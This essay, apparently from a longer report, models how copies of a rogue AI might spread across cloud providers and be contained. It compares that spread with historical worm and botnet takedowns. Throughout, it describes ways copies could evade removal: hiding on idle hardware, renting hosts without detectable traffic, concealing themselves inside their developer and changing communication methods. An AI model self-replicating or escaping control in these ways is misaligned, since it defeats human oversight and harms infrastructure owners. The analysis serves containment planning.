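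In November 2026 Reuters reported a breach of Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. An anonymous source said the intruders had reached its control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote, according to ABP Live's *US Air Force’s Major Cloud Platform Hacked*. As part of its response, the Air Force blocked updates, so staff could not install fixes for newly disclosed flaws. Another source called the breach a minor nuisance that affected no critical or classified systems, according to HeadTopics' *Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One platform, prompting Cyber Command investigation*. The Air Force is a customer of the four companies, so they could presumably still have stopped Cloud One's machines.

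The two-sector model gives a rough idea of what would happen in a worse breach, where an intruder stops all removal at one hyperscaler and copies there last six weeks, while the other four remove copies as before.

| Hyperscaler that stops removing copies | Share of the world's compute | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.30 |
| One of average size | 14% | 2.47 |
| One as large as Google | 25% | 3.35 |

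A provider of Google's size could hold about 31,000 copies of the very large model, nearly as many as all the owners outside the five combined. Running that many would mean taking machines away from paying customers, who would notice quickly. A patient intruder would use only idle hardware, which would hold far fewer copies.

Dividing the machines among more owners would make losses smaller but more frequent. Suppose that at any moment each owner has a 2% chance of being under an intruder's control. With five owners of equal size, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is compromised, and each compromised owner adds about 1.2 to R. With fifty, the chance is 64%, but each compromised owner adds only 0.12. The average R is 1.42 in both cases.

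The risk of losing containment is also similar with five owners and with fifty. If the lax sector removed copies in ten days, R would start at 0.72, and it would take one loss among five owners, or three among fifty, to push it above 1. R would rise above 1 about 10% of the time with five owners and 8% with fifty.

The number of owners matters less than how often each one loses control and whether those losses are independent. If all fifty owners used the same management software, one flaw could compromise them all. If Sutskever is right that neoclouds have weak defences, small owners would probably lose control more than 2% of the time.

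### The price of switching off

If staff lose control of the management system, they can still cut the power to a data centre, but then every customer in the building loses service. Past failures give some idea of the cost. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to Longterm Wiki. An AWS outage in autumn 2025 lasted 15 hours. Estimates of the damage ranged from $38 million to $581 million, according to a software company's chief executive in TechRadar's *Not prepared for cloud outages?*.

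The best-measured outage is Microsoft's of 12–14 November 2026, which cut off email and disrupted video meetings and other office services. The severe phase lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38, according to Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

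The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the outage affected 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion, or about $17 a person, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The insured losses in Howard are much smaller because only some policies cover a technical fault at an outside supplier. Microsoft expected to lose between $200 million and $500 million in revenue, mostly in credits owed to customers, according to Infobae's *Microsoft estimó que la caída de Outlook le costará cerca de 500* (2026).

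If a day's shutdown costs $7 billion and a rogue AI might do $100 billion of damage, which is less than Amodei fears, the shutdown is worthwhile when it has more than a 7% chance of preventing that damage. The people deciding would seldom know that chance, but they would be certain that a shutdown meant giving customers credits and making them angry.

Fear of an outage has already delayed a security measure. In 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys by hand after the practice caused a major cloud outage, according to the security news site CISO2CISO. The 2016 key, which Microsoft had planned to retire that March, stayed in service, and the hackers used it two years later.

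Switching off part of a provider can also bring down the rest. When the November 2026 outage began, about 14% of the server capacity handling Microsoft's email traffic was out of service for maintenance, according to Infobae. That shortage helped trigger a hidden defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. The system sent their traffic to other regions, and in about two hours the failure had reached every region. A provider that took machines offline to look for copies would create a similar shortage, so it would probably have to purge in stages. That would give copies time to move back into the parts it had already cleaned.

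Defenders might also lose some of their own tools. The Microsoft outage affected its security products and the software that companies use to manage employees' devices, according to Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage*. Providers that plan to purge copies together would need a way to communicate that doesn't run on any of their clouds.

A mistake in a purge could spread widely too, since one command goes to every machine. In February 2026 the internet company Cloudflare ran an automatic job to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but the job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers reversed the change. The disruption lasted six hours.

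These figures probably overstate the cost of stopping a rogue AI. Copies that carry their own model need accelerators to run at a useful speed, so a provider could switch off the accelerators and keep email, databases and websites running on ordinary servers. Usually it would only need to close one account. It would need a wide shutdown only if it couldn't tell which machines held copies or no longer trusted its own records. It would be most likely to lose trust in its records after someone had broken into the control plane.

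Customers are also used to interruptions. A tracker cited by Financial Express counted 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, before the largest one began. A purge that lasted a few hours, with some warning, would be less disruptive than several of those. Purges will become more disruptive as more hospitals and banks depend on accelerators, so it would be sensible to rehearse an accelerator-only shutdown before then.

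### When small owners would be safer

In the two-sector model, copies last an average of 20 days with small owners. Concentration helps containment as long as copies at the hyperscalers last less than that on average.

If copies last six weeks at a hyperscaler controlled by an intruder, the advantage of concentrated ownership disappears when 46% of the copies that reach hyperscalers land at a compromised one. If they last a year, 5% is enough. An intruder who goes undetected for a year is therefore the worst case for concentrated ownership. The 2023 breach makes that case more plausible than the hyperscalers' security budgets would imply, because Microsoft missed the breach and a customer discovered it.

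A large provider's reluctance to switch off machines would have to delay removal by nearly three weeks before small owners did as well at removing copies. But defenders have much less time if they want to contain the spread, not just slow it. Even if the lax sector removed copies in ten days, R would reach 1 once copies at the hyperscalers lasted about three days. A provider could take that long to decide whether to accept the cost of an outage.

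A large provider could help copies spread if a system it builds for all its customers has a flaw. The flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID would have been an example if an attacker had found it first. Such a flaw would outweigh the benefit of having few owners if it let copies multiply inside the provider faster than staff could remove them. A flaw in Nvidia's software is not a disadvantage of large owners in particular, because small ones run the same software.

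Having few owners of compute would also help little against a copy hidden inside the AI company that built it, because the staff looking for it would be using systems it might have tampered with. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in August 2026 that the most capable agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden deployment within six months.

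## How does this compare with containing malware on the open internet?

The lack of central control over the internet only partly explains why malware is hard to stamp out. Studies of outbreaks between 2001 and 2018 found that a few dozen internet providers carried most of the traffic between vulnerable machines, and that 50 providers connected more than half of the addresses that sent spam. Defenders struggled mainly because worms spread within minutes, providers had little reason to act, and many owners didn't know that their machines were infected. Defenders would be better placed against a rogue AI that needed data-centre hardware. One that ran on home computers would have most of malware's advantages, and it could change its methods without waiting for a programmer.

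### Twenty minutes to block a worm

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands hadn't done so after six weeks. Repairs were too slow to stop a worm, so in 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied in *Internet Quarantine* whether blocking its traffic would work instead.

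One simulation included 360,000 vulnerable hosts scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected host tried ten random addresses a second, as the Code-Red worm did, and took about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable host.

Under blacklisting, every network refuses traffic from hosts on a shared list of infected machines. In the simulation, this held the worm to 1% of vulnerable hosts over 24 hours if each infected host was listed within 20 minutes of infection. A host that everyone blocks after 20 minutes has infected one other on average (R = 1). Content filtering looks for a distinctive pattern in the worm's traffic, so identifying one pattern blocks the worm's traffic from every infected host at once. Filtering could start as late as two hours into the outbreak and still hold the worm to 1%.

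A faster worm leaves much less time to respond. If infected hosts tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to take effect within 3 minutes, and filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10%. All these figures assume that every network takes part.

The researchers then dropped that assumption, using a map of 11,582 networks and the real locations of Code-Red's victims. When the 20 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, the worm reached a minority of hosts, and with 40 providers it reached fewer than 5%. When three-quarters of all networks filtered only at their customers' borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of hosts. Filtering at the big providers worked better because other networks' traffic passed through them. Ten of them were on about 88% of the paths between vulnerable hosts.

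Even in 2001, a few dozen companies could in principle have contained a worm like Code-Red if they had agreed on what to block and blocked it automatically within two hours. They couldn't have contained one ten times as fast. It would still have reached at least 18% of hosts however quickly the 100 best-connected providers reacted, because it would have spread along the few paths that crossed none of those providers' networks.

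A rogue AI that starts a new copy every five days would give defenders 360 times as long to respond as Code-Red did. If each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, as in Palisade's laboratory test, they would have only one and a half to three times as long. Content filtering would be less useful. Moore and colleagues noted that it does no better than blacklisting against a worm that changes its form for every victim, and the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built writes a new attack for each machine. A copy that rents its next host sends no attack traffic, so neither method would detect it.

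### Fifty providers, half of the infected addresses

By 2005 criminals were using infected computers mainly in botnets, which sent most of the world's spam. To locate these computers, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues used a spam trap in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010). The trap was an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used for real mail. About 138 million IP addresses contacted it between 2005 and 2008, and the researchers matched them to their internet providers.

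Ten internet providers accounted for about 30% of infected addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. Adding the next 150 raised the share by only eight percentage points. Estimates of the total number of providers ranged from 4,000 to 100,000, so a government that wanted to reach most of the infected machines needed to contact only a tiny fraction of providers. Addresses don't correspond exactly to machines, since one machine can use several addresses over time and several machines can share one. But the pattern also held for daily averages, which reduce the first of these errors.

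This is less concentrated than AI compute, of which five companies own 71%, but far more concentrated than if it were spread across millions of owners whom nobody could organise.

Providers made little use of their position. One with more than four million customers told the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. A typical estimate at the time was that 5% of customers' machines were infected, which would have meant 200,000 cases for this provider. Even a 1% rate would have meant 40,000.

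Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their number of infected addresses, and even within Germany or the United States they differed at least tenfold. These differences lasted, with 34 providers among the 50 with the most infected addresses in all four years. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because the trap missed infected machines when their provider blocked the channel they used to send mail directly. But such large and lasting differences suggest that a provider's own choices matter a good deal.

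Larger internet providers had slightly fewer infected addresses per customer than smaller ones. Some security researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that very large providers had less to fear from neglecting security because nobody would dare disconnect them. The version of the study that the OECD published had the same result, according to Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010). The result mildly supports the idea that large owners look after their networks better, although home internet connections are very different from rented accelerators.

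### Six years of Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, shows what happens to infected machines after defenders cut off the operators controlling them. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 web addresses that it generated with a formula. The operators had to register only one of these addresses to send new instructions to all the machines. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains worked out the formula and registered or blocked the addresses before the operators could use them.

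This mostly worked, but two small mistakes in March 2009 let the operators reach part of the botnet and install a new version. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and made the defenders' work harder. In April the operators used the updated machines to sell fake antivirus software to close to a million people. After that, the defenders had largely cut them off.

Some of the addresses now led to sinkholes, servers that recorded every infected machine that contacted them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed these records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections kept rising without the operators because each infected machine automatically searched for others to infect. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still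 infected after six years, even though Microsoft had published a fix before the worm appeared.

Six of the countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean up their machines. Infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Most infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, so the centres' lack of focus on offices and universities doesn't explain this. The researchers thought the providers might have ignored Conficker because nobody controlled the botnet any more. Ignoring it would have been a mistake, because a computer open to one infection is open to others. About 15% of the addresses that contacted a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more recent and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

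How far Conficker spread in each country had more to do with general computing conditions there than with any campaign against it. A measure of national computing development and the rate of unlicensed software use together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after the researchers adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing access. Automatic updates are a form of central control that doesn't rely on internet providers. They let one company repair millions of machines it doesn't own, but only if the owners leave updates on.

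### Cutting off infected customers

Internet providers got much better results when they did more than warn customers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that had several million customers, some with devices infected by Mirai, malware that spreads among cameras, routers and other household gadgets, often by trying their factory passwords. Of the 96 million infected addresses they recorded worldwide between January 2016 and April 2018, about 88% were at home broadband providers and only 0.2% at hosting companies.

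The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider sent one group an email with instructions. It put another group in quarantine, where customers could reach only 41 approved websites and saw the instructions whenever they tried to open another page. It told the third group nothing for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
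|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Sent an email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantined the customer | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantine made a measurable difference and email did not, although the groups were small and the gap between 92% and 74% is only about seven customers. Customers could leave quarantine by submitting a form saying they had fixed the problem, and the provider could not directly check whether they had. Many misunderstood what was wrong, and some ran antivirus software on their computer when the infected device was a camera.

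Many of the devices recovered without help largely because restarting a device removes Mirai. A rogue AI would probably keep its files on a disk and survive a restart, so the 74% is weak evidence about how easily one could be removed. Only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier were infected again in the next five months, although similar devices in the researchers' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes of being cleaned. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

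Quarantine shortened the median infection by about 60%. If it shortened the average infection by as much, quarantining every infected customer would cut R by about 60%. But the provider relied on an outside list that included only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see, and quarantining one infected customer in ten would cut R by only about 6%.

The provider also never quarantined its business customers, whose median infection lasted 198 hours. Çetin and colleagues thought quarantine would be hard to extend to more providers because they have little incentive to adopt it. A provider pays to handle calls from annoyed customers, while an infected camera mostly attacks people who aren't the provider's customers.

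### Two takedowns

Defenders can also target the servers that control a botnet. In 2008 the groups behind several of the largest botnets rented such servers from McColo, a hosting company in California. The botnets run from these servers sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. But McColo depended on two larger companies for its internet connection, and both cut it off on 11 November after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation (Clayton, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, 2009).

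Spam fell immediately. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, measured a drop of about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low ones counted only mail that had already passed a first set of filters. At a British provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that mail to nonexistent addresses, a sign of spammers guessing addresses, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000.

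The botnets' operators soon began to recover. Another carrier reconnected McColo for a few hours, and in that time the infected machines started sending spam again. Two weeks after the takedown, two botnets, Asprox and Rustock, had new command servers, according to eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*. A third, Mega-D, was sending large volumes of spam again by 8 December, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008). Spam was then at about 97 billion messages a day, 63% of its level on the day McColo went offline, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets*.

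One botnet, Srizbi, didn't come back in those first weeks. It had once sent half of all spam, and *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) reports that its command servers were mainly at McColo. A specialist quoted by eWeek expected spam never to return to its old level without Srizbi. Spam was back at that level by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the takedown, because the loss of the largest botnet had made room for others.

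A more recent operation, in May 2025, ended in much the same way. Microsoft, the US Justice Department and Europol acted against Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords from infected Windows computers. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected computers in two months, and they formed a botnet in the broad sense that they reported to servers under one group's control. With a court order, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses that the operation relied on, while the Justice Department took over the sites where Lumma's customers logged in.

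By July, the number of accounts that Lumma targeted was back near its previous level, according to the security company Trend Micro. Lumma's operators had moved some of their web traffic away from Cloudflare, an American company, to other providers, including one in Russia.

Both operations removed the servers but left the operators free to rent new ones. Almost any hosting company could supply replacements, so the operators lost months at most. The defenders against Conficker achieved a more lasting result because they blocked the botnet's new addresses every day for years instead of acting once.

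Copies of a rogue AI could recover from a similar loss without an operator. In the two-sector model with an R of 1.30, the population doubles every 40 days. If defenders removed 60% of the copies at once, the same percentage by which Spamhaus saw spam fall, the population would recover in about 53 days.

### Malware and replicating AI side by side

| | Ordinary malware | AI with a very large model | AI with a small model | AI that copies only instructions |
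|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible hosts** | Hundreds of thousands to millions for one flaw | At most about 125,000 sets of accelerators worldwide, most of them busy | Millions of data-centre accelerators, plus uncounted gaming cards | Almost any small server |
| **Owners of the hosts** | Millions of households and companies | Five companies own 71% of the compute | The same five, many smaller companies, and households | Many hosting companies, but few sellers of capable models |
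| **Size of a copy** | Up to a few megabytes | About 10 TB | About 27 GB | About 50 KB |
| **Who can remove it** | The machine's owner; the internet provider can only disconnect it | The owner of the data centre | The data centre's owner, or a household that may not notice | The hosting company, or the company that runs the model |
| **How it pays** | Victims pay for power; operators sell spam or stolen data | Rent of $400–640 an hour, or theft | Rent of $1–2 an hour, or theft | Fees for using the model |
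| **How fast it adapts** | A new version every month or two (Conficker) | Possibly within a single attack | A new attack for each target, many of which fail | As fast as the model it calls |

The figure of 125,000 is the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, divided by the 160 that a very large model needs. It is an upper limit for the same reasons that the earlier count of hosts outside the hyperscalers is. The pace of change given for Conficker is from its first months, when its operators released new versions in December, March and April.

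### What helps the defender

The clearest reason a rogue AI would be easier to contain than malware is that its hardware is expensive. Conficker used so little of each computer that owners could ignore it for six years. A copy of a rogue AI would occupy an accelerator that costs money by the hour, so someone would have a reason to check what it is running. The places that could run a very large model are also few enough to list.

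A cloud provider also has more power over an infected machine than an internet provider does. The internet provider in the Mirai trial could cut off a home's connection, but it relied on the customer to repair the infected device, such as a camera, and often nobody knew which device was infected. A cloud provider can stop a rented machine without the customer's help, once it knows which one to stop.

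Whether cloud providers have better incentives than internet providers depends on how the copy got in. A customer whose account was stolen will probably dispute the bill, so the provider may lose money until it acts. But a copy that pays for its computing brings in income, and McColo showed that a company can ignore complaints about paying customers. McColo still depended on other companies for its internet connection. A small accelerator company that refused to remove rogue copies would too, and its carriers could disconnect it, though its honest customers would also lose their service.

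Copies that carry only instructions depend on a capable model, which is harder to replace than McColo's servers were. But they can switch models, so cutting off their access at one company would probably gain as little time as disconnecting McColo did.

### What helps the AI

A botnet takedown works at once because infected machines wait for orders. The spam stopped the day McColo went offline, and Conficker did little harm after defenders took over the addresses it called. A copy of a rogue AI that has its own model needs no orders. Blocking its contact with other copies might stop it from sharing discoveries, but it could still work, earn money and spread alone. Defenders would have to find every copy, which is what they did worst against Conficker.

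Defenders against Conficker could also calculate in advance which addresses it would try, because every infected machine used the same formula. To change the formula, the operators had to write a new version and get it onto the machines. Copies of a rogue AI could change how they communicate whenever a method stopped working. If each copy chose a new method, they would lose touch with one another, but that matters less to copies that can spread without help.

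Arrests would also help less against a rogue AI. In 2011, the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people connected with the Conficker fraud, and a botnet whose operators are in prison may never receive another update. If someone deliberately released a rogue AI, the police could arrest that person, but the copies would keep operating.

Neglected machines are the greatest worry in containing small models. Conficker's decline of 37% a year corresponds to an average life of about two years per infection. If 1% of new copies of a model landed on machines whose owners were as inattentive as Conficker's victims, and each of those copies started a new one every five days, they would add about 1.6 to R. That would keep the population growing even if every other copy disappeared instantly.

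Two years is an upper limit. Conficker was still infecting new machines while its numbers fell, so owners must have been cleaning the old ones somewhat faster than the totals imply. A copy that kept a gaming card busy day and night would also slow the owner's games and raise the electricity bill. Above all, a home computer would be a poor place to spread from. If each copy needed 50 days to start another instead of five, the same 1% would add only 0.16 to R.
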